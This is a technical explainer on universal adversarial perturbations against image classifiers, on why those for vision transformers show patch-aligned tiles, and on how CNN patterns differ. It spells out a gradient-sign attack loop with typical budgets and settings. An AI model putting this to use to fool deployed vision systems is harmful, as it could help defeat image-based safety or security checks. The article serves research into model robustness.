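# Patch-like universal adversarial perturbations in vision transformers, and why those for convolutional networks look different

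## What is a universal perturbation, and how do the two kinds of network read an image?

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed, faint pattern that changes an image classifier's answer on most images it is added to. Researchers have computed UAPs mainly for two families of neural network. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into square blocks, called patches, and relate the patches to one another. The UAPs for the two families usually look different when amplified enough to be visible. A UAP for a ViT tends to show tiles or a grid that follow the patch boundaries, while a UAP for a CNN shows textures that don't follow them.

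"Patch-like" here describes only this look. The perturbation still covers the whole image and changes each pixel slightly. An "adversarial patch", as the term is used in the literature, is instead a conspicuous sticker that hides part of a scene.

### The definition

The idea comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Let f be a classifier that assigns a label f(x) to an image x, and let δ be an array of numbers the same size as the image. Then δ is a universal perturbation for f if it meets two conditions:

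- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε
- f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most images x

The expression ‖δ‖∞ means the largest absolute value in δ, so the first condition limits the change in any pixel value to at most ε, the perturbation budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ε to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, and most later work has kept that figure (often written 10/255, for pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1). They also tried limiting the overall length of δ, but only the per-pixel limit matters here.

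The second condition compares the model's prediction for the perturbed image with its prediction for the original image, not with the true label. "Most" is deliberately loose because, as Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, there is no natural cutoff above which a perturbation counts as universal. The first UAPs changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, depending on which of six CNNs was attacked. None of those images had been used to compute the perturbations.

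An image-specific perturbation, by contrast, is a pattern that the attacker computes for a single picture. Each new picture requires a new optimisation with access to the model, whereas a UAP only has to be added to the picture. Park and colleagues express the technical difference as the constraint that the same δ must serve every input. This constraint makes a universal attack harder. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that on ImageNet, image-specific perturbations can often do serious damage with a budget of about 2, whereas the customary budget for universal ones is 10.

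The constraint also seems to change how a network responds to the perturbation. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed a CNN an image alone, a perturbation alone, and their sum, then correlated the resulting scores across all classes. With a universal perturbation, the scores for the sum followed those for the perturbation, and the image acted like noise. With an image-specific perturbation, the roles were reversed. The effect was stronger for UAPs that push images towards one chosen class than for ordinary ones, and the main analysis rests on one image and one CNN. Still, if the network responds to the pattern more or less independently of the image beneath it, the pattern's shape is evidence about the network, which is a reason to look at pictures of UAPs.

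The sticker attack does not use a budget. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced one region of the image with a sticker and left the rest alone. They optimised the sticker over many images, at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work anywhere in view. In their demonstration, a CNN labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Such a sticker is also universal, because it does not depend on the scene. But the attacker chooses its outline, so a square sticker does not show whether the model cuts its input into squares. From here on, "patch" means only a block of a ViT's input.

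### How to compute one

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went through a set of 10,000 images one at a time. Whenever the current δ failed to change an image's label, they used an existing attack called DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, added it to δ, and shrank the result to fit the budget. They made several passes until δ fooled the network on enough of the images. This works but is slow because each image needs its own inner optimisation, and Shafahi and colleagues note that the outer loop is not guaranteed to converge.

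Later methods have largely replaced that procedure with ordinary gradient steps. Shafahi and colleagues treated the search as a single maximisation: find the δ within the budget that makes the model's average loss as high as possible. The loss is the same kind of number that training drives down, and it is high when the model gives little probability to the label it is supposed to give. Their version learned a perturbation 13 times faster than the original. In its simplest form the loop runs as follows:

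1. Start with δ = 0 everywhere.
2. Draw a batch of images, add δ to each, and run them through the model.
3. For every pixel of δ, compute how the loss would change if that pixel value rose a little. This is the gradient. Average it over the batch to get g.
4. Move δ a small step uphill: δ ← δ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size and the sign keeps only the direction for each pixel.
5. Clip every value of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
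6. Repeat from step 2 with a new batch.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, give typical settings: a budget of 10/255, a step of 1/255, batches of 250 from a pool of 10,000 images, and 20 passes. That makes 800 steps, and ten in the same direction can take the perturbation at a pixel from zero to its limit. They label each image with the model's prediction on the clean version, so the attacker needs no true labels.

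The usual loss has no upper bound, so a δ that made the model very wrong about one image could raise the average loss without fooling the model on many others. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss that any single image can contribute. Liu and colleagues pool several noisy gradients before each step. With this method, they reached a fooling rate of 98.4% on VGG16, a widely used CNN, compared with 78.3% for the original procedure.

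None of these six steps is specific to patches or filters. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, ran one such loop on both CNNs and ViTs, using their own loss, which pushes the model's internal description of the perturbed image away from that of the clean one. They changed only the step size and the number of passes between the two families. If the same loop produces tiles for one family and not the other, the likely cause is the gradient in step 3, which depends on how the model processes its input.

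The update rule can also affect how a perturbation looks. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked a single CNN with different rules, plain gradient steps gave a noisy-looking perturbation, while rules that normalise the gradient, as the sign in step 4 does, gave clear geometric structures and even checkerboards. The noisy perturbation was also a much weaker attack. A regular pattern therefore points to a ViT only if it lines up with the patch grid, and pictures from papers that used different optimisers are not strictly comparable.

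### How a vision transformer reads an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which applies the transformer, a design from language processing, to pieces of an image instead of words. The ViT cuts a square image into square patches with no gaps or overlap. Commonly, the image is 224 pixels wide and each patch is 16 pixels wide, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

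The model arranges those 768 numbers into a vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix, which is the same for all 196 patches. This step is called the patch embedding. The resulting vector, called a token, represents the patch from then on. Tokens in the Base model coincidentally also have 768 values, while the Large model makes tokens of 1,024 values from the same 768 pixel values per patch.

The tokens don't yet encode where their patches were in the image, so the model adds a position embedding to each one, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. It also puts a classification token at the front, which corresponds to no part of the image. The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the Base model) that alternate two operations. The first, self-attention, computes a set of weights over all the tokens for each token and uses them to mix information from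 all of them into that token, so the top left corner can influence the bottom right from the first layer on. The second is a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the label from the classification token.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that only two steps in the vision transformer's design build in the two-dimensional layout of images, namely cutting the image into patches and adjusting the model when the image resolution changes. The model has to learn all other spatial relations from data.

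### How a convolutional network reads an image

A CNN starts from a much smaller window. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the operation: a filter, say 3 × 3 pixels, sits on a corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value under it by a weight, and adds up the products to give one output number. Then it moves along and does the same again with the same weights. The distance between one position and the next is the stride. For an image i pixels wide, a filter k wide, a stride s and a border of p zeros on each side, the output width is

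⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. A 3-pixel filter with stride 2 and a border of one zero turns 224 pixels into 112 outputs. Since the filter is wider than its stride, neighbouring windows overlap, and the pixel column where they meet counts towards both.

The same formula gives 14 for the patch embedding, which has a filter 16 wide, a stride of 16 and no border. The formula applies because the patch embedding is itself a convolution, as Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, though one with an unusually large filter and a stride equal to the filter's width. The difference that matters here is therefore whether the windows overlap.

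Xiao and colleagues replaced the patch embedding with a short stack of ordinary 3 × 3 filters to make ViTs easier to train, which also allows a direct comparison between the two. In their smaller models, four such layers with stride 2 reduce a 224 × 224 image to a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as the patch embedding produces. Each position in the convolutional grid depends on a region 31 pixels wide, and neighbouring regions start 16 pixels apart, so they overlap by 15 pixels. The patch embedding's regions don't overlap, so each pixel belongs to exactly one token, and adjacent pixels on either side of a patch boundary enter the model through different tokens.

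The division between the families is not exact. *MSPE* (2024) separates standard ViTs from transformers with overlapping patch embeddings, such as MViT, where the stride is smaller than the filter. In the following chapters, "ViT" alone means the standard, non-overlapping kind.

### Measuring success

An attacker who lacks access to the target model can compute the perturbation on an available model, the surrogate, and then try it on the target. Transfer means that the perturbation works on a target that was not used to compute it. Papers also call the surrogate the "source" and the target the "victim". *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses surrogates in the same way to attack models that match pictures with text, rather than image classifiers.

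Papers commonly use two measures of success, which give different values. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, as in the second condition of the definition. The attack success rate is the share of images that the model misclassifies under attack. Some papers calculate this rate over all images, others only over those that the model classified correctly before the attack.

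Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly. A perturbation then makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. Of the 10 images it already mislabeled, five get a different wrong label, one happens to get the correct label, and four keep the same label. The perturbation has changed the predicted label on 45 + 5 + 1 = 51 images, and the model is now wrong on 45 + 5 + 4 = 54.

| Measure | No perturbation | With the perturbation |
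|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 0% | 51% |
| Attack success rate, all images | 10% | 54% |
| Attack success rate, initially correct images only | 0% | 50% |

The choice of measure hardly matters for a strong attack, but it matters a great deal for a weak one because the measure in the second row starts at the model's ordinary error rate. The name a paper uses doesn't reliably show which measure it reports. Zhang and colleagues (2020) use "fooling ratio" for the share of misclassified images, and Park and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of images that the model assigns to one class chosen in advance.

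The difference affects comparisons between ViTs and CNNs. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack success rate as the share of images classified differently from the true label, including those the network gets wrong without an attack. On the paper's test images, ViT-B/16 (the Base model with 16-pixel patches) classifies 90.7% correctly without an attack, and ResNet-50, a standard CNN, classifies 93.0% correctly. A perturbation that changed no predictions would therefore have a success rate of 9.3% against ViT-B/16 and 7.0% against ResNet-50.

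## What do universal perturbations for vision transformers look like?

The most direct comparison comes from Benz and colleagues, who computed UAPs for two ViTs (ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16) and two CNNs (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). They used the same algorithm and a budget of 10/255 for every network, then amplified the UAPs for display. The UAPs for the ViTs showed a tile pattern, as did those for MLP-Mixer, which also cuts the image into patches but has no self-attention. Benz and colleagues report no tiles for the ResNets.

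Amplification is necessary because a change of 10 grey levels or less is hard to see in a photograph. Ye and colleagues, for instance, stretch the range from −10 to 10 over the full scale from 0 to 255. Zero becomes mid-grey, and a step of two grey levels between neighbouring pixels becomes a step of about 25. This stretching can't create an edge at a patch boundary, but it can make a very slight one look prominent. So a picture of an amplified UAP is better evidence that a grid exists than of how strong the grid is.

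The attacks that Benz and colleagues compared were about equally strong, with success rates of 93.9% on ViT-B/16 and 91.9% on the standard ResNet-50. Weak attacks can look noisier, so a gap in strength might have explained why the perturbations looked different. ViT-L/16 was harder to fool, at 84.8%, and its UAP seemed to be the smoothest, meaning that neighbouring pixels had similar values. The link between smoothness and a lower success rate may be a coincidence, since the comparison included only two ViTs.

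Benz and colleagues state that the division into patches causes the tiles, but they didn't test this by changing the patch size or moving the grid. Their models also differed in training data as well as architecture, since the ViTs were first pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of photographs than the one used for the standard ResNets. Benz and colleagues concede that such factors are nearly impossible to rule out with publicly available models.

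In a toy experiment in the same paper, Benz and colleagues trained a small ViT, a small CNN and a fully connected network (in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer) on just two images, one with a vertical black stripe on grey and the other with a horizontal one. Each network had between 4.5 and 5 million parameters. They then computed image-specific perturbations to make each network mistake one image for the other. The ViT's perturbations consisted of square patches, while those for the other two networks showed clear stripes and no patches. Neither the training data nor the size of the network can explain that difference. However, the perturbations were large. With one of the attacks, the overall length of the perturbation was 27.8 for the toy ViT, compared with 0.47 for ViT-B/16 on photographs.

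### Grids in perturbations for single images

Researchers have also observed a grid in image-specific perturbations. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) described one in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, some months before Benz and colleagues did. They attacked ViTs and ResNets with eight gradient steps and a budget of one grey level, a tenth of the usual budget for UAPs, and showed examples for two models of each family. The ViT patterns clearly aligned with the patch boundaries, whereas the ResNet patterns were "more spatially incoherent".

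This comparison is better controlled than the one for UAPs. All four models pictured were pre-trained on JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images, and the attacks used the same budget and number of steps for both families. The attacks were also similarly effective. With this pre-training, accuracy on 1,000 test images fell to 5.4% for ViT-B/16 and 8.1% for ResNet-101x1, its paired CNN. The result also shows that the alignment doesn't depend on a large budget.

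Image-specific perturbations still differ from UAPs. For every model they pictured, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the largest changes around the foreground object, so any grid was mixed with a pattern that followed the photograph, whereas a UAP has no particular photograph to follow. The two kinds also respond differently to being shifted. Park and colleagues tested this with perturbations that push images towards a chosen class, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Image-specific ones dropped to the chance level of 10% when shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept part of their effect. Grids in image-specific perturbations make the tiles in UAPs more credible, but they can't show how regular or common those tiles are.

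A more recent example comes from Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. Activation maximisation adjusts an input until a chosen unit in a network responds as strongly as possible, normally to visualise what the unit has learned. Zhu and Cangelosi started from photographs of a ladybird, a monarch butterfly and a pineapple instead of random noise, and raised the score of a wrong class, which produces adversarial examples. The perturbations for ViT-B/16 had a grid-like or checkerboard-like pattern, which was absent or less structured for the CNN ResNet50V2. Zhu and Cangelosi think the difference is "possibly" due to the ViT's patches and its lack of a CNN's built-in spatial assumptions.

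However, the ViT's perturbation had a budget of 0.05 and the ResNet's only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255 and 2.5/255. Zhu and Cangelosi amplified both perturbations tenfold, so in the pictures the ViT's could depart from zero by half of the brightness range and the ResNet's by only a tenth. A faint grid in the ResNet's perturbation would therefore have been much easier to miss. Their method also penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This discourages fine checkerboards but tolerates flat areas with sharp edges, so it may have influenced the shapes in both sets of pictures.

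It is also unclear whether the squares were 16 pixels wide, as they should be if they follow the patches of ViT-B/16. The width matters because checkerboards also appear with CNNs. Shafahi and colleagues found them in UAPs for a CNN, and *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) presents methods that reduce checkerboard artefacts in the gradients of ResNets at every layer.

### Tiles, lines or stripes?

The phrase "patch-like stripes" comes from *One Pixel is All I Need* (Deng and Zhou, 2024), a paper about backdoor attacks. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a chosen trigger in the image later produces a chosen label. Deng and Zhou mention in passing that adversarial samples for ViTs "consistently exhibit noticeable patch-like stripes", citing two works.

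Neither work uses the phrase. The comparison by Benz and colleagues describes a "tile pattern" in the UAPs and "square patches" in the toy experiment. The stripes in that paper appear in the toy images and in the perturbations for the CNN and the fully connected network. *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, a backdoor study by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), uses one learned noise pattern for all images, but it describes the resulting changes as imperceptible and mentions neither tiles nor stripes. The evidence for the word "consistently" is therefore little more than the pictures in the first paper.

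Deng and Zhou reason that a UAP for a ViT could look patch-like simply because each patch has a different texture, which makes the outlines noticeable. But they "still observed visible patch contours" in adversarial examples they created themselves. They suspect that gradients differ between the edges and centres of patches, so that the "stripes" (apparently these contours) emerge gradually as the attack proceeds.

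Three different patterns can hide behind such descriptions:

- **Square tiles with differing textures.** Each patch has its own texture, and the boundary is visible only because the texture changes there. The UAPs described by Benz and colleagues fit this best, and it is also the explanation that Deng and Zhou consider first.
- **Thin lines along the patch boundaries.** The pixels at the edge of a patch differ from those inside, whatever the texture. The contours that Deng and Zhou saw in their own examples are the main support for this.
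- **Stripes inside a tile.** None of these works clearly describes this in a perturbation for a ViT. Zhu and Cangelosi do mention directional stripes, but in images synthesised to excite units in the first two layers of ViT-B/16, which are not adversarial perturbations.

The alignment reported by Bhojanapalli and colleagues could be tiles or lines, because both follow the patch boundaries. The pattern in Zhu and Cangelosi is also ambiguous, since "grid" suggests lines and "checkerboard" suggests alternating tiles. An explanation for tiles requires only that the model handles neighbouring patches separately, whereas one for lines requires something to be different about the pixels at a patch's edge.

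### Has anyone measured the grid?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how strongly a perturbation for a ViT follows the patch grid. For an image 224 pixels wide with 16-pixel patches, at least three simple measurements are possible.

One is to compare the jumps between neighbouring pixels at patch boundaries with the jumps elsewhere:

R = (average |difference| across a patch boundary) / (average |difference| inside a patch)

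An R near 1 would mean that the boundaries do not stand out. In each row, 13 of the 223 pairs of neighbouring pixels straddle a boundary. Tiles with different textures would raise R if the textures were fairly smooth. Lines along the boundaries could also raise it.

Another option is autocorrelation, which compares the perturbation with a shifted copy of itself. If the same pattern recurs in every patch, the match should be unusually good at shifts of 16, 32 and 48 pixels. The third is a Fourier transform, which splits the perturbation into waves of different frequencies. If a pattern repeats exactly every 16 pixels across the image, it contains only waves whose number of cycles across the width is a multiple of 14, such as 14, 28 or 42. Peaks at those frequencies would reveal the grid. Neither method would reliably detect tiles with unrelated textures, since nothing repeats from patch to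 patch. Using both methods together with R would help to tell the patterns apart.

Many studies have analyzed the frequencies of adversarial perturbations, but to answer broader questions than this one. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) examined perturbations for 1,000 images and found that those for ViT-B/16 spread over almost the whole spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 had most of their energy at low frequencies. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) instead found that, under an attack on the phase of the image's Fourier components, the distortion was concentrated at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for the other models. The papers may disagree because they used different attacks, which suggests that a perturbation's overall spectrum depends on the attack as well as the architecture.

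*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested which frequencies in attacked images reduce accuracy. The study removed all frequencies above a cutoff from clean and attacked images, then compared accuracy on the two sets. When only low frequencies remained, CNNs were almost equally accurate on both. ViT-B/16 and two other transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. This is a difference between the families, but it isn't evidence that transformer perturbations are tiled, because the grid frequencies span the low, middle and high bands. In a 224-pixel image, they run from 14 cycles per image to the maximum of 112.

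Averaging a spectrum over directions, as one of the analyses in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) does, can obscure a grid even when the spectrum is detailed. The lowest grid frequency would appear at four points of the two-dimensional spectrum, two for the horizontal direction and two for the vertical. A ring through those points contains roughly 88 frequencies, so averaging over it would weaken the signal about twentyfold.

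### How good is the visual evidence?

The evidence so far comes from people looking at amplified pictures from a handful of models. It is strengthened by the fact that four research groups using different attacks all noticed a structure that followed the patches or looked like a grid. In the best-controlled of these comparisons, the ResNets had the same budget and training data as the transformers and did not show this structure. But only Benz and colleagues compared UAPs for transformers and convolutional networks, and their pictures come from a single algorithm.

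That is a limitation because a UAP's appearance depends on the loss function as well as the update rule. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that UAPs computed with different loss functions had different patterns, whereas changing the training dataset made little difference. Descriptions also depend on what the writer notices. For example, *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes UAPs computed on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as resembling buildings mixed with nonsensical writing. Nobody seems to have asked viewers to sort UAPs by architecture without telling them which model each came from.

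A visible grid in a transformer's heat map doesn't necessarily come from its attention windows. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) examined heat maps of the image regions that contribute to a model's prediction. Those for Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, had conspicuous square blocks, which came from enlarging a map of 7 × 7 values to the size of the image. Two models without Swin's shifted windows had blocks that were just as strong or stronger. Perturbations have one value for every pixel and colour, so this enlargement can't explain their tiles. Swin's gradient maps also had a finer texture aligned with the windows, which is closer to the patterns in perturbations, but the paper reports it as "a qualitative observation rather than a measured effect".

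## How does cutting an image into patches produce the pattern?

Benz and colleagues attribute the tiles in their pictures to the division into patches, but they don't work out how the division produces the tiles. The link follows from the first layer of a ViT and the chain rule. This derivation gives the form that the gradient must have in a standard ViT, but only a few experiments give evidence on whether finished perturbations match it.

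### The gradient on one patch

In symbols, the embedding step described earlier turns the pixel values x_i of patch i into the token

z_i = E x_i + p_i

where the matrix E is the same for every patch and the position embedding p_i differs from place to place.

The pixels of patch i affect the rest of the model only through z_i. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to that token, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss would rise if each entry of z_i rose a little. Everything after the embedding contributes to g_i, including self-attention and the final classification. The chain rule then gives

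gradient on patch i = Eᵀ g_i

where Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped. The position embedding drops out because it is a constant, although it still influences g_i, since the later layers process the whole token.

Each row of E is a filter that can be viewed as a 16 × 16 pixel colour image. In the forward pass, each entry of the token measures how well the patch matches one filter. The gradient on patch i is Eᵀ g_i, which is a sum of the same filters weighted by the entries of g_i, so only the weights differ between patches.

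The patches also don't overlap, so each pixel gets its gradient from a single token. When two neighbouring pixels sit on either side of a patch boundary, the left pixel's gradient comes from g_i and the right edge of the filters, while the right pixel's comes from g_{i+1} and the left edge. Nothing in the embedding makes these two values similar, though they may happen to be. If the patches overlapped, some would straddle the boundary and contribute to both pixels.

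The forward direction has a matching blind spot. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) used it in *Steal the Patch Size* to find the patch sizes of commercial models. They showed vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, a 6 × 6 grid of coloured squares and asked for the size of the grid. As they varied the width of the squares, accuracy fell sharply at regular intervals. They attribute this to widths that are multiples of the patch size, where each patch contains a single colour and all the edges lie between patches, so no token contains an edge. The spacing between the drops gives the patch size, once any resizing of the image is taken into account.

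The patch embedding therefore neither helps nor hinders an attack whose perturbation jumps at a patch boundary. Later layers could still detect a difference between neighbouring tokens, but in the counting task they evidently did so poorly, even though the colours were as far apart as the pixel scale allows.

### A one-dimensional example

A row of pixels and one filter with four weights, (−2, 1, 3, −1), can show the effect of overlap between windows. If the gradient arriving at every output is 1, each output passes the four weights back to the four pixels in its window, and a pixel in several windows receives the sum of the weights passed to it.

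With a stride of 4, as in a patch embedding, each pixel lies in one window, so the filter repeats. With a stride of 2, each pixel lies in two windows. Every other pixel receives −2 + 3 = 1, and the ones between receive 1 − 1 = 0. With a stride of 1, each pixel lies in four windows and receives −2 + 1 + 3 − 1 = 1, except for the three pixels nearest each border, which lie in fewer windows. At the left end, these three receive −2, −1 and 2.

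| Stride | Windows per pixel | Gradient away from the borders | After the sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −2, 1, 3, −1, repeated | −, +, +, −, repeated |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 0, repeated | +, 0, repeated |
| 1 | 4 | 1 everywhere | + everywhere |

The pattern's period equals the stride. It is 16 pixels for ViT-B/16, whereas a CNN whose first layer has a stride of 2 should show a period of 2 pixels from that layer.

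With a stride of 4, the sign step in the attack loop treats −2 and −1 alike, and 1 and 3 alike, so after enough steps the row settles at −ε, ε, ε, −ε, repeated. This pattern has the same period as the gradient but more contrast. It has no jump at the window boundaries because the filter's first and last weights are both negative. The repetition can therefore be obvious even when the tiles have no visible outline.

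The pixels with zeros in the stride-2 row receive the difference between the gradients arriving at two neighbouring outputs, which is zero only if the two gradients are exactly equal. If they differ slightly, the sign step turns the difference into a full-sized change in one direction or the other. With a stride of 4, unequal gradients can only scale a tile or reverse its sign, and its boundaries stay where they are. A real patch embedding has hundreds of filters, so unequal gradients also change the tile's texture.

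Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, analysed the same backward operation in networks that generate images, where each point of a small image contributes to a square of a larger one. They traced many checkerboard patterns to uneven overlap between these squares, which occurs when the filter width is not a multiple of the stride. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, for example, some pixels receive twice as many contributions as others along a row, and four times as many in two dimensions. Uneven overlap can't explain the tiles of a ViT, because each pixel lies in exactly one patch, so the learned weights are the only available source. Odena and colleagues found that learned weights can produce such patterns even when the overlap is uniform.

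Two of their observations support the link between stride and period. First, when they trained an image generator using gradients from a second network, the generated images had a strong pattern with a period of two pixels if that network's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild pattern if the first layer was ordinary. Second, DeepDream, a program that changes an image step by step to activate a network's units more strongly, produced severe artefacts when the image stayed at the same position in the network's input, and weaker ones when the position changed at each step.

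The usual loop for computing a UAP keeps the perturbation fixed relative to the patch grid, so each step adds to the same tiles. If the derivation is right, shifting the image and the perturbation together by a random number of pixels before each step should weaken the tiles.

The position of the grid also affects what current ViTs compute. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) moved the grid by half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions, then averaged the results with those for the original grid. He used DINOv2 and DINOv3, two generations of ViTs trained without labels, for tasks such as assigning a category to each pixel. Averaging improved the results in every setting he tested. On street scenes, for instance, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.9% to 53.5%. Averaging over ordinary image shifts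 already gave 53.2%, so perhaps half of this small gain comes from the grid offsets. The experiment measured predictions rather than gradients, but it confirms that the output depends to some extent on which pixels share a token.

### Why universality makes the tiles more regular

In an image-specific perturbation, g_i depends on the photograph. For a UAP, the attacker averages the gradient over many images. Since E is the same for all of them, the average gradient on patch i is

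average of Eᵀ g_i = Eᵀ ḡ_i

where ḡ_i is the average of the gradients arriving at that place in the grid.

g_i can be split into a part that all images share at that place in the grid and a part that varies from image to image. Averaging over a batch leaves the shared part unchanged. If the images are unrelated, it shrinks the varying part by a factor of the square root of the number of images, which is about 16 for a batch of 250. Hundreds of further batches reduce the varying part again. The perturbation therefore accumulates mostly the shared part, which depends on the place in the grid and on the model.

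This picture is slightly too simple. The attacker computes the gradients with the current perturbation already added, so ḡ_i changes during the attack. The change probably helps. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the network's scores followed the universal perturbation and the image acted like noise. If that is right, gradients from different images should become more alike as the perturbation grows.

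Deng and Zhou came closest to testing the averaging step. For many published models, they summed the gradients over 1,000 photographs, and separately over 1,000 images of random noise. The sums for ViTs showed a clear patch-like pattern, which Deng and Zhou attribute to the parameters that all patches share. The noise images are more informative because they contain no objects, so the content of photographs can't be responsible for the pattern. However, they judged the pattern by eye, and a sum of gradients on unperturbed images corresponds only to the first step of an attack.

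### When would all the tiles be identical?

If ḡ_i were the same at every position, the perturbation would be one 16 × 16 tile repeated 196 times. Two conditions together would guarantee this.

1. The model treats patches interchangeably, so that shuffling them doesn't change its answer.
2. The images have the same statistics everywhere. More precisely, suppose that every image moves by some whole number of patches, and whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. The collection as a whole must then be statistically unchanged.

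Under these conditions, all positions in the grid are equivalent, so every patch has the same expected gradient. The perturbation starts at zero, so the first step produces identical tiles. Adding identical tiles to the images keeps the positions equivalent, so every later step also produces identical tiles. In practice, the finite number of images in a batch would introduce small differences, which the sign step could enlarge.

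A ViT without position embeddings meets the first condition exactly, as Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*. They trained a Base-size model of this kind with 16-pixel patches, and it classified 81.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 82.8% for the same model with learned position embeddings. So a ViT can do nearly as well without any information about where the patches were.

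The arrangement of pixels matters far more. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped almost all the pixels with others across the image before cutting it into patches, making the same swaps in every image, accuracy fell to 57.6%. They suspect that the swaps also make the shared filters less useful, because the pixels in different tokens no longer have a common arrangement. A standard ViT may still rely heavily on its position embeddings, even if another model can learn to work without them.

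Deng and Zhou's backdoor experiments give some evidence about standard ViTs. They trained models to respond to a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of the image, which is also the bottom right corner of the last patch, then moved the square at test time. In ViTs, the square still worked well at the same position within other patches, much better than it did in CNNs. So for this trigger, the position within the patch mattered more than the choice of patch. However, a white square is much more conspicuous than a change of 10 grey levels, and these models had been trained to respond to it.

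Position embeddings break the first condition, since p_i influences g_i. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in ViT-L/32, a Large model with 32-pixel patches, the learned position embeddings were similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column. If g_i varies smoothly with p_i, the tiles should also change gradually across the image, and those in the same row or column should look somewhat alike. This is a conjecture, and g_i may not vary so smoothly after a dozen or more layers.

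There is better evidence that position embeddings leave traces that don't depend on the picture. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) describes artefacts in feature maps, which show the tokens' internal values arranged as an image. The artefacts stay in roughly the same places across very different images. They also appeared when the model received only position embeddings as input, and a ViT trained without position embeddings didn't have them. *ElasticDino* (2026) found related artefacts concentrated in parts of the image with little detail. Where the image is a uniform colour, the position encodings are the only input that differs between tokens.

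Neither work examined gradients. But averaging over images would preserve a signal that stays in place while the images change, so it is reasonable to expect position embeddings to make the tiles of a UAP differ.

Real photographs don't meet the second condition. Their subjects tend to be near the middle, and the sky is usually at the top, so the average gradient at a central patch will differ from the one at a corner patch. The sign step removes much of the difference in size, so corner tiles can end up as strong as central ones. But the filters are still mixed in different proportions, which gives the tiles different textures. The tiles will probably resemble one another without being identical.

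### Does the embedding allow only a few patterns?

Another possible explanation for why the tiles look alike is that the patch embedding, which compresses each patch into a token, leaves the attacker only a few directions in which to push the pixels.

In some models, the patch embedding does limit which patterns the gradient can form. The gradient on a patch, Eᵀ g_i, is a weighted sum of the rows of E, so the possible gradients span at most as many dimensions as E has rows. In DeiT-Ti, a very small ViT with 16-pixel patches, a token has 192 values and a patch has 768, so the gradient is confined to at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. In ViT-B/16, a token has as many values as its patch, so the embedding need not exclude any pattern.

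Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, measured how much of a patch various pretrained embeddings exclude by computing the dimension of the null space, the set of changes to a patch that leave its token unchanged. The tiny model in their comparison has the same token length as DeiT-Ti.

| Model | Pixel values per patch | Values per token | Dimension of the null space |
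|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny/16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small/16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base/16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large/16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |
| ViT-base/32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |

Changes in the null space don't affect any later layer. Liu, Singh and colleagues show an example in which noise of this kind visibly alters the image but the model's predictions stay the same.

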